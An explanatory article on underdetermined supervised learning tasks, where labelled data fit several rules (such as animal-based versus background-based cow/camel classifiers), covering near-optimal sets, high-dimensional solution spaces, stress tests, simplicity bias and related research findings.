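# Underdetermined supervised tasks: when the labels fit more than one solution

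## What does it mean for labels to leave a task underdetermined?

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph, with a label, such as "cow", and the program searches for a rule that predicts labels from inputs. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks a rule with low average error on the labelled examples. People then apply the rule to unlabelled inputs.

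A supervised task is underdetermined when several rules fit its labelled data equally well but disagree on other inputs that matter. Many papers use the word "underspecified" instead. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the situation to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, x + y = 10 holds for (3, 7), (9, 1) and infinitely many other pairs, and nothing in the equation favors one pair over another.

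*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. Suppose the training data consist of 500 photographs of cows on grass and 500 of camels on sand. One classifier (a rule that sorts inputs into classes) identifies the animal. Another uses only the background, labeling grass "cow" and sand "camel". Both label all 1,000 photographs correctly.

The usual safeguard is a held-out test, in which developers randomly set aside some of the labelled examples before training and score the trained classifier on them afterwards. But the held-out photographs come from the same collection, so they too show only cows on grass and camels on sand, and both classifiers score 100% again. Separating the two classifiers requires a kind of photograph the collection lacks, such as a cow on sand.

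| Photograph | In the training data? | Animal classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow |

The animal's shape and the background are both cues, meaning properties of the input that predict the label. Each classifier is a solution, a rule that fits the training data. The intended solution is the one the task's designers want the model to learn, which here is presumably the animal classifier. The background classifier is a shortcut, a solution that relies on an unintended cue and fails when that cue predicts a different label from the intended one. A cow on sand is a disputed input, meaning that the solutions label it differently.

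The animal is the intended cue for a cow classifier only because of common knowledge about what people want from one. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) give the similar example of cars in cities and birds in nature. They add that it would be sensible to prioritise colour or texture over shape when recognising traffic signs or segmenting medical images, so a general rule to rely on shape would not help. They use the term "underspecification gap" for the difference between the information in a dataset and the information a model needs to do the task as people want it done.

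### A two-dimensional example

Lee and colleagues also use an artificial task small enough to work through by hand. Each input is a point with two coordinates, x1 and x2. In every training point the coordinates have opposite signs, and the class is 1 when x1 is positive and 0 when x1 is negative. So (0.8, −0.3) and (0.2, −0.9) belong to class 1, and (−0.5, 0.4) and (−0.1, 0.7) belong to class 0.

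The rule "x1 is positive" fits all of these points. So does "x2 is negative", since on the training points one holds exactly when the other does. In fact every rule of the form

a·x1 − b·x2 > 0

fits, provided a and b are non-negative and not both zero. At a class-1 point, x1 and −x2 are both positive, so neither term is below zero and at least one is above it. At a class-0 point the signs flip and the sum is negative. Setting b to zero gives "x1 is positive", setting a to zero gives "x2 is negative", and the values in between tilt the boundary from one to the other.

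At (0.5, 0.5) the expression equals 0.5·(a − b), so the class depends on whether a exceeds b, which the training data do not constrain. The rule "x1 is positive" gives class 1 there, and "x2 is negative" gives class 0. A million more points with coordinates of opposite sign would not eliminate any of these rules. Even a label for (0.5, 0.5) would only narrow the family. If the label were class 1, every rule with a greater than b would still fit, including "x1 is positive" and 2·x1 − x2 > 0. At (0.2, 0.8), the first of these gives class 1 and the second gives class 0.

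D'Amour and colleagues show the same effect without images or classes, in a standard epidemic model with two unknown numbers: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. For example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the model itself, so the bad forecasts come from early data that fit too many pairs, not from a wrong model.

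### Formal definitions

Lee and colleagues make the idea precise with the ε-optimal set, or near-optimal set. Let F be the collection of rules that a learning method can represent, and let L(f) be the average error of a rule f on the distribution that the training data come from. For a small threshold ε, the near-optimal set is

F(ε) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ ε },

that is, every available rule whose average error stays at or below the threshold. In the two-dimensional task the whole family of tilted boundaries belongs to the set even when ε is zero.

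Two members of the set cannot differ much on the training distribution. If each rule's error, the share of inputs it gets wrong, is at most 1%, the two rules disagree on at most 2% of inputs, because they agree wherever both are right. A held-out test can tell them apart only on those inputs. Away from the training distribution, the definition puts no limit on how much they can disagree.

Whether the disagreement matters depends on where people will use the model. Lee and colleagues therefore compare near-optimal rules on target data, which are inputs from the setting of use, usually without labels. They count two rules as equivalent if both give the same answer on every target input. If the target data are (0.5, 0.5) and (0.2, 0.8), the infinitely many boundaries fall into three groups: those that give class 1 at both points (when a is greater than 4b), class 1 at the first point only (when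 a is greater than b but at most 4b), and class 0 at both (when a is at most b). Even a very large near-optimal set is harmless if all its members agree on the target data.

The near-optimal set is also called the Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) credits Breiman (2001) with the observation that many models fit the same data equally well. Teney and colleagues regard the Rashomon effect as almost synonymous with underspecification, except that it doesn't cover how the models behave on data from elsewhere.

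D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification as a property of a pipeline, the whole procedure that produces a model: the type of model, the training data, the method of minimising error and the final held-out test. A pipeline is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar error on the training distribution. The predictor it returns then depends on choices that don't affect the held-out score, such as the random seed, the number that sets the model's starting values. The two definitions differ slightly because the near-optimal set may contain rules that a given pipeline would never reach.

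The standard workflow that Teney and colleagues describe does not correct itself when the labels fit more than one solution. Developers split the data at random into training and validation parts, choose a type of model, minimise its error on the training part, and then adjust the design by trial and error until the validation score is as good as they can make it. At each step they compare candidates by their errors on data from one distribution, where neither the animal classifier nor the background classifier makes any.

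### Complete and partial correlation

In the cow and camel data, the two cues agree on every training example. This is a complete correlation, so no label separates the cues. In a partial correlation, some examples break the pattern. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photographs show an animal against the other animal's usual background. The background classifier gets those 50 wrong and scores 95%, while the animal classifier still scores 100%, so the labels now favour the intended solution.

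How strongly the labels favour the intended solution depends on the number of exceptions. With one exception in 1,000 photographs, the background classifier scores 99.9%. A real animal classifier also makes some mistakes, such as missing a calf half hidden by a fence. If it scores 99.5%, a developer who keeps the model with the higher score will keep the background classifier. An imperfect correlation between animal and background can therefore be nearly as troublesome as a perfect one.

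Researchers often control the strength of the correlation. In Waterbirds, a widely used benchmark, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. Lee and colleagues removed the exceptions from its training data to make the correlation complete. In another experiment, they varied a "mix ratio" from 0, where the correlation is complete, to 1, where the training data have the same mixture as the target data.

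To find out which cue a model relies on, an evaluator has to change or separate the cues. An evaluation designed to do this is called a stress test, and D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds. A stratified test scores each subgroup separately, such as waterbirds on land, and the lowest subgroup score is the model's worst-group accuracy. A shifted test draws its inputs from a different distribution, such as photographs from desert farms. A contrastive test changes individual inputs, for example by pasting the cow onto sand, to see whether the model's answer changes. On a test with equal numbers of the four kinds of photograph in the table, the background classifier would have an average accuracy of 50% and a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

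### Problems that look similar

Every label in the cow and camel collection is correct, so checking all 1,000 again would still leave both classifiers at 100%. If an annotator had marked a camel as a cow, correcting that label would repair the data.

Annotators may also disagree about an input because the input itself is unclear, as when one person takes a distant brown shape for a cow and another takes it for a camel. Solutions that fit the labels can disagree even about an input that is clear to everyone, such as a sharp photograph of a cow on sand, which people will all call a cow.

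Held-out tests are meant to catch overfitting. For example, a rule that stores the training photographs and guesses on everything else would score 100% on those photographs and about 50% on new ones. *Inductive Bias*, a set of course slides from Brigham Young University, gives the standard remedy of taking a validation set out of the training data, choosing a model from the point where accuracy on that set flattens, and keeping a separate test set to predict future accuracy. The background classifier passes all of these checks because it generalises perfectly to new photographs of the same sort.

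Underdetermination is hardest to distinguish from structural conflict, in which the unintended cue carries information that the intended cue lacks, so the best-scoring model has to use it. Suppose that in a tenth of the photographs the animal is too far away for its shape to show. A classifier that uses only shape must guess on those and scores about 95%, while one that uses the background whenever the shape is missing scores 100%. The two no longer fit the labels equally well, and the training data favour the classifier that uses the unintended cue.

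D'Amour and colleagues give surgical ink as an example. Doctors draw on the skin around lesions they judge to be cancerous, so a photograph of a marked lesion also records the doctor's judgement. That judgement may rest on information the image does not show, and the ink can then make predictions more accurate than the lesion's appearance alone would allow. But a system meant to help make the diagnosis will not have the ink to use.

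In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without ink markings. They tested a neural network approved as a medical device for the European market on the pictures. Without ink, the network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles as benign. With ink on the same moles, that fell to 45.8%, and false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, it rose to 97.2%.

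The network clearly responds to ink, but it is less certain why it learned to. Winkler and colleagues suggest that markings may have been common in the melanoma images of the training set, which would fit either explanation. If the look of a lesion were enough to recognise every melanoma, a solution that ignored ink would score just as well, and the task would be underdetermined after all. Calling the case structural assumes that the doctors knew something the image doesn't show. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

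D'Amour and colleagues offer a way to tell structural conflict from underdetermination. Under structural conflict, models from identical training runs should all show the same defect, whereas an underspecified pipeline can produce models that fail in different ways. Different failures across runs are good evidence of underdetermination, but a shared defect is weaker evidence of structural conflict, since every run might learn the same shortcut for reasons unrelated to the score. The distinction matters in practice because developers who want the intended behaviour must give up some accuracy on the held-out test only if there is structural conflict.

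### The older form of the point

Philosophers described this problem before anyone trained an image classifier. Nelson Goodman (1983) poses it as a riddle about emeralds in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, which contains lectures he gave in London in 1953. Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green. Now let "grue" apply to things examined before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

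Mentioning a time in its definition doesn't set "grue" apart from "green", because which word needs a time depends on which words a speaker treats as basic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains this using "bleen", which means blue if examined before t and green otherwise. A speaker whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. The two vocabularies are symmetrical, so the form of the words doesn't show which to prefer, and Goodman writes that you can find regularities anywhere.

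Goodman's own solution was to prefer the better "entrenched" words, those that people have used more often in past predictions. This rules out "grue" but helps little with the cow example, since people have long used both "cow-shaped" and "on grass" as ordinary descriptions. When two conflicting hypotheses both have support and nothing overrides either of them, Goodman classed them as nonprojectible, meaning that the evidence so far doesn't justify adopting either.

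The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the same point about machine learning in a 1980 technical report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A program that allows every possible rule and has no preference among them cannot classify anything beyond its examples. The table of cows and camels illustrates this. It has four kinds of photograph, so there are 16 possible rules for labeling them "cow" or "camel". The training data fix the labels for two of the four kinds, which leaves four rules. Two of those rules label a cow on sand "cow" and two label it "camel", and more photographs of cows on grass will not change that split.

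The choice between these solutions depends on the learning method's inductive bias, which is anything that leads it to one solution rather than another that fits the data equally well. A method needs such a bias to generalize from its training photographs to the held-out ones. A good held-out score is evidence that the bias suits new photographs of cows on grass, but it is no evidence that the bias favours the animal over the ground.

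## Why do high-dimensional problems have so many solutions?

The dimension of an input is how many numbers it takes to describe it. A point in the earlier artificial task takes two, while a digital photograph takes at least one for every pixel. *Dependable Exploitation of High-Dimensional Unlabeled Data in an Assumption-Lean Framework* (2026) gives medical records as another example, since one patient's history can include many lab results, diagnoses, prescriptions and physiological measurements. Such inputs are collected routinely, but each label takes an expert's time, so a dataset can easily have more numbers per input than it has labels.

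### More weights than examples

A linear model multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting it exactly means solving one equation per labelled example, with the weights as the unknowns. With d weights and n examples, the exact solutions form a space of dimension d − n, provided no example's input is a weighted sum of the other inputs.

If a set of weights reproduces every label, adding a vector v to it does not change the training predictions as long as v gives zero on each training input. This puts n conditions on the d entries of v, so the weights can move in d − n independent directions without affecting the fit.

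Take three weights and two photographs. The first number in the input records whether the picture shows a cow's shape, the second whether it shows grass, and the third whether it shows sand. A cow on grass is (1, 1, 0) with label 1, and a camel on sand is (0, 0, 1) with label 0. The two equations are

w1 + w2 = 1 and w3 = 0,

so the weights (t, 1 − t, 0) fit for every value of t. Since 3 − 2 = 1, the solutions form a line. The prediction for (1, 0, 0), a cow with neither grass nor sand, is t, which can be any number at all. With t = 1 the model relies only on shape, with t = 0 it relies only on grass, and with t = −50 it predicts −50.

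The labels determine the predictions for weighted sums of the training inputs and for no other inputs. For example, (1, 1, 1) is the sum of the two training inputs, so every solution predicts 1 + 0 = 1 for it.

A common choice is the solution with the smallest norm, which here means the smallest sum of squared weights. That sum is t² + (1 − t)², which is lowest at t = 1/2. The model then divides the weight equally between shape and grass, and predicts 1/2 for the cow with neither grass nor sand. This prediction comes from the preference for small weights, which is an inductive bias, since neither label implies it.

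If 1,000 photographs each consist of a million numbers and are independent in the sense above, the set of exact solutions has 999,000 dimensions. There are also exact solutions for any other set of 1,000 labels, including labels from coin flips, so a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence that the model has found a real pattern. A classifier is even less constrained, because it only has to put each photograph on the right side of a threshold, and a small enough change to any of the weights will keep it there.

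Modern neural networks often have more weights than examples too, and D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a natural consequence. But counting weights overstates the number of solutions that matter. Two networks with different weights can compute the same function, for example if they are identical except that two internal units are swapped. Other solutions differ only on inputs that never occur in practice. If cows and grass appeared together in every picture, the value of t would make no difference. Teney and colleagues make this point about photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Two models may respond differently to a change in one isolated pixel, but natural photographs rarely differ in that way.

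Teney and colleagues define a "degree of underspecification" to count only the solutions that behave differently. It is the share of the available models, by volume, in the largest group where every member has low training and validation error and any two members disagree on almost all inputs from outside the training distribution. With two classes, no group of three can meet that condition, because two models that both disagree with a third almost everywhere must agree with each other almost everywhere. A usable count would have to require less disagreement.

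### Chance matches and tied cues

Some surplus solutions fit the training labels only by luck. Suppose that each of d binary cues is an independent coin flip on every photograph and has nothing to do with the animal. A given cue matches all n labels with probability 1/2ⁿ. A cue that is wrong every time is just as useful, because a rule can predict the opposite, so the expected number of cues that match exactly or in reverse is

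d · 2^(1−n).

With a million cues and 20 labels, ten for cows and ten for camels, this is 1,000,000 / 524,288, or about 2. With 40 labels it is about 0.000002. One more label offsets a doubling of the number of cues, so a small number of labels can rule out even a very large number of irrelevant cues when each cue is considered on its own.

Rules that combine cues take more labels to rule out. A million cues form about 500 billion pairs, and under the rule "cow if the two cues agree", each pair has a 50% chance of matching any given label. At 40 labels about one pair still matches them all, and at 60 practically none does. A linear model, which can give every cue its own weight, can fit the labels by chance until there are about as many examples as weights. A held-out test can detect these chance fits, since a cue that matched 20 training labels by chance will be right on only about half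 of the new ones.

Collecting more data in the same way doesn't separate cues that the collection method ties together. If a photographer finds cows only in pastures and camels only in deserts, the background matches the next label with probability 1 instead of 1/2, so even a million photographs can't rule out a rule based on background. A held-out test from the same collection doesn't expose that rule either. D'Amour and colleagues connect this to a lack of positivity, which in causal inference means that some combination of circumstances, such as a cow on sand, has no chance of appearing in the data.

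More data from the same source does not remove a near-tie either. A background that matches the animal 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of matching all of the first 1,000 labels. By 10,000 labels, a mismatch is almost certain, so the background rule no longer fits exactly. But it is still 99.9% accurate, and more examples only make the estimate of that accuracy more precise. The rule therefore stays in the near-optimal set at any threshold of 0.1% or more, however large the dataset.

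High-dimensional inputs contain more cues, so at least one cue is more likely to be tied to the label. Suppose the way photographs are gathered has a 1% chance of tying each cue to the label, independently of the others. The chance of at least one tie is then about 10% with 10 cues and over 99% with 500.

The difference between luck and ties matters when interpreting experiments that vary the amount of data. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study of prostate cancer, uses smaller training sets as a proxy for greater underspecification. It uses 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 cases. This is a sensible way to vary how many solutions fit by luck. But every set comes from the same pool of 68,345 cases, so a tie that runs through the whole pool would be just as strong at 8,000 cases as at 100.

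Teney and colleagues conclude that larger datasets and models will not by themselves supply the knowledge that a task leaves out. A larger dataset may still help distinguish between solutions that fit the existing labels equally well if it includes new sources, such as photographs from desert farms. A few hundred of those would do more to separate shape from background than a million more photographs from the pastures.

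### Three simple models

D'Amour and colleagues work through three models simple enough to show where the alternatives come from. The first is the epidemic model described earlier, which has only two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the infectious period D, so underdetermination does not require high dimension. In a population of N people, of whom S are still susceptible and I are infected, the number of infections changes at the rate

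dI/dt = (β·S/N − 1/D)·I.

Early in the epidemic, S/N is close to 1, so case counts from that period determine only β − 1/D. D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and adjusts it in small steps to reduce the error. Changing only the starting guess for D produced widely different forecasts. Two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

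Counting cases more often in the first weeks would barely help determine β and D, but counting them later would help. The two pairs from the earlier example, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2, both start with growth of 0.2 a day. Once a fifth of the population is no longer susceptible, S/N is 0.8 and the growth rates are 0.14 and 0.06. Forecasts are needed earlier than that, so epidemiologists use outside information, such as the course of the infection in individual patients, which constrains D, and how often people meet, which constrains β.

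In the random-feature model, the alternatives do come from size. The model is a neural network with a single layer of N internal units. The weights W going into the units are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the weights θ coming out, so the prediction for an input x is

f(x) = θ · σ(Wx),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function. As a real-world parallel, D'Amour and colleagues describe a study that measures a very large number of genes, which reflect a much smaller number of biological mechanisms, and keeps only a subset of the genes as inputs.

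If there are at least as many units as training examples, some choice of θ fits every example exactly, and training picks the one with the smallest norm. D'Amour and colleagues show that as the input dimension, the number of units and the number of examples all grow in fixed proportion, two networks with different random W end up with practically the same error on new data from the training distribution. But the networks compute functions that are nearly as different as two functions with that error can be.

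Two equally accurate networks can respond very differently when the inputs shift. For any given network, there is a fixed vector, much shorter than the inputs, that roughly triples the network's error when added to every test input. The same shift hardly changes the error of a second network with an independent W. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs agree with the formulas. Every such network has a weak direction like this, determined by the random draw of W.

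This is a worst case, since the shift is tailored to one network and real data would rarely move in exactly that direction. The result proves that equally accurate models can have different weaknesses, but not whether ordinary changes in the data would expose them. Testing that requires experiments with deep networks on real tasks.

The genomic example uses real data from UK Biobank, a large British health database. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up the small contributions of many genetic variants, places in the genome where people differ. People often inherit neighbouring variants together, so many variants are nearly interchangeable as predictors. D'Amour and colleagues predicted the fluid pressure inside the eye, which matters for glaucoma. They found 4,054 variants associated with eye pressure and sorted them into 129 clusters of highly correlated variants. Researchers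 commonly keep one variant per cluster. With about 31 variants per cluster on average, there are up to about 10¹⁹³ possible selections.

They tried 1,000 selections. PLINK, a standard genetics program, made one, and they picked the other 999 at random from each cluster. For each selection, they trained a linear model on 82,309 people whom they classed as British by genetic similarity, then tested it on 9,662 other people from that group and 14,898 people outside it. All 1,000 models had similar errors on the British test data, but their errors varied far more on the non-British data. Most models still predicted better there than a model using only age, sex and body mass index, though by very different margins.

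A model's rank on the British data only weakly predicted its rank on the non-British data. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.135 (95% confidence interval 0.070 to 0.20). PLINK's selection did slightly better than the random ones on the British data but no better on the non-British data.

Each of these models has only 129 genetic weights, plus a few for age, sex and body mass index, against more than 82,000 examples, so it has no surplus dimensions. Alternative solutions exist because neighbouring variants are correlated, and adding more British volunteers would not weaken those correlations. The rank correlation is low partly because the British scores are so close together that their order is largely noise. But a developer who has only British data has only those scores to choose between the models.

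### How many different rules can networks learn from one set of images?

All three examples start from a task and look for other solutions. *Task Discovery* (Atanov, Filatov et al., 2022) instead fixes a set of images and a type of network, and searches for labellings the network can learn. Any division of the images into two classes counts as a labelling, whether or not it makes sense to a person.

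The agreement score is how often two networks give the same answer on new images. Both networks are trained on the same labelled images, and only random details such as the starting weights differ. The new images need no labels. With two classes, a score near 0.5 means that the networks agree no more often than they would by chance, so the training labels have not led them to a common solution. A high score means that training repeatedly produces the same solution, which may still be a shortcut.

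If networks average 95% accuracy, their agreement score is at least 0.9. A high agreement score is therefore necessary for good accuracy, but it is not sufficient.

Atanov and colleagues tested the score on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes. They trained networks on 45,000 images and compared their answers on another 5,000. They made 20 human labellings by dividing the ten classes into two groups of five in different ways, and 20 random labellings by coin flips. The networks reached zero training error on all 40, but the agreement score was about 0.85 on the human labellings and close to 0.5 on the random ones. The random labellings are an example of a fit by luck, since the networks reproduced all 45,000 labels but gave unrelated answers to new images.

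To find other learnable labellings, they used another network to assign the labels, adjusting it to raise the agreement score. Repeated searches returned similar labellings, so they added a penalty for similarity. They measured similarity as the share of images on which two labellings match, treating labellings that differ only by swapped class names as identical, so the lowest possible value is 0.5. The search on CIFAR-10 produced 32 labellings with high agreement scores and an average similarity of 0.51. The same images therefore supported at least 32 practically unrelated rules that networks learn consistently.

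There are probably many more learnable labellings than *Task Discovery* found. The paper notes that its search need not find them all, and it missed most of the human ones. Learnable labellings are still a tiny fraction of the total, since none of the 20 drawn at random from all possible labellings was learnable. But there are 2⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible labellings, so even a tiny fraction can be a very large number.

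Some of the 32 labellings seem to follow colour, with blue skies and water in one class and orange images in the other. Others follow no pattern people can easily see. Atanov and colleagues built one such case by hand, labelling each image by whether the green value of a single fixed pixel was above a threshold. Networks trained on these labels were 96% accurate on new images, with an agreement score of about 0.98. Replacing all the other pixels with noise hardly changed the accuracy, while randomising that one pixel reduced it to chance. So networks can learn a rule that depends on one number out of thousands, even though a person comparing the two classes would probably see no difference.

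A learnable rule becomes a rival solution only if it gives the same labels as the intended rule on the training images. Across all of CIFAR-10, a typical discovered labelling matches a human one on not much more than half of the images, so the human labels easily rule it out. Atanov and colleagues created a rival solution by training networks only on the images where the two labellings agreed. They then tested the networks on the images where the labellings disagreed, without changing any pixels or labels.

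For the original ten classes, where this kind of selection can produce only a partial correlation, test accuracy was 78% with a random split and 41% with the selected split. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, accuracy at recognising blond hair fell from 94% to 42%. The rival labelling for CelebA came from an untrained network with random weights, so no one had searched for it. These splits were deliberately chosen to produce low test accuracy, so the results are little evidence of how often real datasets contain such correlations. But they show that a rival solution can exist without odd or faulty images, because every image in the selected training sets was ordinary and correctly labelled.

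Atanov and colleagues also paired labellings from a set of 10 discovered and 4 human ones. For each pair, they trained networks on images where the two labellings agreed and tested them on images where they differed. When the agreement scores of the two labellings differed enough, the networks learned the one with the higher score. When the scores were close, the networks' answers on the test images matched neither labelling, but separately trained networks still gave mostly the same answers, so they had learned a third rule that also fitted the training labels.

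## Which solution does training pick?

The labels in Atanov and colleagues' last experiment did not favour the third rule over its rivals, so the networks must have learned it because of their inductive bias. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) summarise earlier research as showing that, among the solutions that fit the labels, ordinary training arrives at the one that best matches its inductive bias. This claim is close to a tautology unless someone can predict which solution that will be.

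### Where the bias comes from

The bias comes partly from the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and partly from the initial weights. Suppose a linear model receives two numbers per photograph, one for the animal's shape and one for the background. The two cues always agree in training, but the background number is four times as large. A cow on grass is (1, 4) with label 1, and a camel on sand is (−1, −4) with label −1.

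If both weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 4) to them, so they stay in the ratio 1 to 4. The score for a cow on sand, which is (1, −4), is proportional to 1·1 + 4·(−4) = −15, so the model labels it a camel. The weights (1, 0) would also reproduce both training labels exactly, but gradient descent never reaches them from zero. If training started at (1, 0), the error would already be zero, so the weights would stay there and the model would label the cow on sand correctly. Real networks start from random weights, so runs that differ only in the random seed can end in different solutions.

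Another part comes from the architecture, the arrangement of a network's units and the calculation each unit performs. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions, which is known as simplicity bias. Many researchers attributed this bias to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimiser, which adjusts the weights after each small batch of examples. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points instead to work on untrained networks, which already tend to compute simple functions with random weights. This tendency depends heavily on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each unit. The common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero.

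Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a larger dataset, changes the network's starting weights and the cues it can already detect. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, another image benchmark, Benoit and colleagues found that replacing the best combination of architecture and pretraining with the second best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. They used methods that force a model to find a second solution, so the figure may not carry over to ordinary training. Language models can also learn a task from examples in their prompt, without changing their weights, and the wording of the prompt then affects which solution they use.

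### Cues that always agree in training

Researchers can study this choice by making two cues agree on every training example and separating them only in the test. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) placed handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset above photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Every image in one class had a zero above a car, and every image in the other had a one above a truck. They used 50,000 of these images for training and 10,000 for testing.

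Shah and colleagues trained four widely used image networks, which all classified the joined images with 100% accuracy. When they replaced the digit in each test image with a randomly drawn digit but kept the vehicle, accuracy fell to chance. Replacing the vehicle and keeping the digit had no effect on the networks' answers. The scores behind the answers hardly changed either, so a network's confidence was about the same for a zero above a truck as for a zero above a car.

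One of the four networks reached 95.4% when given only the vehicle half, so the vehicles were not too hard to learn. But that is less than 100%, so the digit was also the slightly more accurate cue in practice.

Shah and colleagues removed that advantage in artificial data with 50 coordinates. One coordinate was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated them. The classes alternated in five bands along each of the other 49, so separating them took four thresholds. Each coordinate alone allowed 100% accuracy. The networks used only the one-threshold coordinate, and scrambling the other 49 together made no difference. The result was the same with 249 banded coordinates and one simple one. When Shah and colleagues deleted the simple coordinate, networks trained on the same number of examples learned the banded ones and reached 100% accuracy, so a lack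 of capacity or data doesn't explain why the earlier networks ignored them.

Longer training does not seem to help. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) used a ten-class version of the joined images, in which each digit always appears with the same class of photograph. Its network relied mainly on the digits, and accuracy on images with mismatched halves did not improve later in training.

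The bias can even outweigh a difference in accuracy. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, the simple coordinate could predict only 95% of the labels, while every other coordinate, now with seven bands, could predict all of them, so the labels favoured the more complex solution. Even after a search over learning rates, batch sizes and other training settings, the networks still used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on the held-out test. They scored between 98% and almost 100% on the training data, which is more than the simple coordinate allows, so they had probably memorised some of the exceptions.

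A noisy simple cue doesn't always have this effect. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) also found that a network used a low-level cue when a high-level one was equally present. But when false patterns made the low-level cue less reliable, the network began to use the high-level cue as well. The high-level cue, a set of symbols, took by far the most passes through the data to learn. The paper suggests that when two cues fit equally well, training settles on the one that takes fewer steps to learn.

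### Which cues do networks use?

A digit and a truck differ in many ways, so the joined images don't show what makes one cue easier than another. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) compared several kinds of cue under equal conditions. They added colours to dSprites, a set of computer-drawn shapes. In their training images, colour, shape, scale and orientation all varied together, so any one of them gave the correct label. With three classes and a test that includes every combination of cues, a network that uses only colour scores 100% when the test is labelled by colour and 33.3% when it is labelled by shape.

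Three kinds of network, each trained from ten different starting points, all relied mostly on colour. The plain feed-forward network and the vision transformer used almost nothing else, while the ResNet also picked up some scale, then shape, then orientation. When colour no longer predicted the label, scale took its place.

Scimeca and colleagues then estimated how complex each cue is by looking for the smallest ResNet that could learn it with under 1% error on the training set.

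| Cue | Parameters needed |
|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 |
| Scale | 4,600 |
| Shape | 17,600 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 |

This is also the order in which the networks used the cues. Scimeca and colleagues explain it with a result about networks with random weights. The probability that such a network computes a particular function f is at most roughly

2^(−a·K(f) + b),

where K(f) is the length of the shortest description of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, ten more bits of description lower this ceiling by a factor of about 1,000. Solutions that use complex cues would therefore occupy only a small part of the space of possible weights, where training is unlikely to end up.

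Researchers took networks that already used a given cue, disturbed their weights and trained them again on images where all the cues agreed. Networks that used colour returned to colour even after large disturbances. Networks that used shape, scale or orientation drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew. The amount of disturbance a solution withstood did not perfectly match how readily networks used its cue, since shape solutions withstood more than scale solutions even though networks used scale more readily.

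The complexity estimates also depend on the type of network. The shortest description of a function can't be computed in general, so Scimeca and colleagues counted the parameters of a ResNet instead. Their table therefore shows what is simple for a ResNet. All three kinds of network favoured colour, which suggests that the most favoured cue does not depend much on the architecture, but four cues are too few to support a general law.

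When ethnicity, gender and age all gave the same label for photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The pattern was weaker than with the drawn shapes, and none of the three cues fully accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used an unlabelled cue.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how often the cue gives the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the cue from the input. They generated inputs of 100 numbers from two hidden cues and varied each cue's availability by scaling its contribution to the input. The intended cue gave the correct label 90% of the time. Even the best possible classifier uses both cues when both are imperfect,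 so they compared the networks with that classifier.

When the cues were equally predictive, networks relied too much on the larger one. If the shortcut was large enough, they relied on it more than on the intended cue, even though it was less predictive. This happened, for example, with a shortcut that was right 85% of the time when its contribution was 64 times as large as the intended cue's. Adding layers increased the excess reliance.

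Linear models showed little of this bias. The cues here often disagreed, and enough disagreements determine the best weights for a linear model, which can use a smaller weight to compensate for a larger input. In the earlier example of the cow on sand, the cues always agreed, so the labels did not determine the weights and the size of the inputs decided them. Hermann and colleagues proved, using an approximation for very wide two-layer networks, that availability biases a network with ReLU units but not a linear one.

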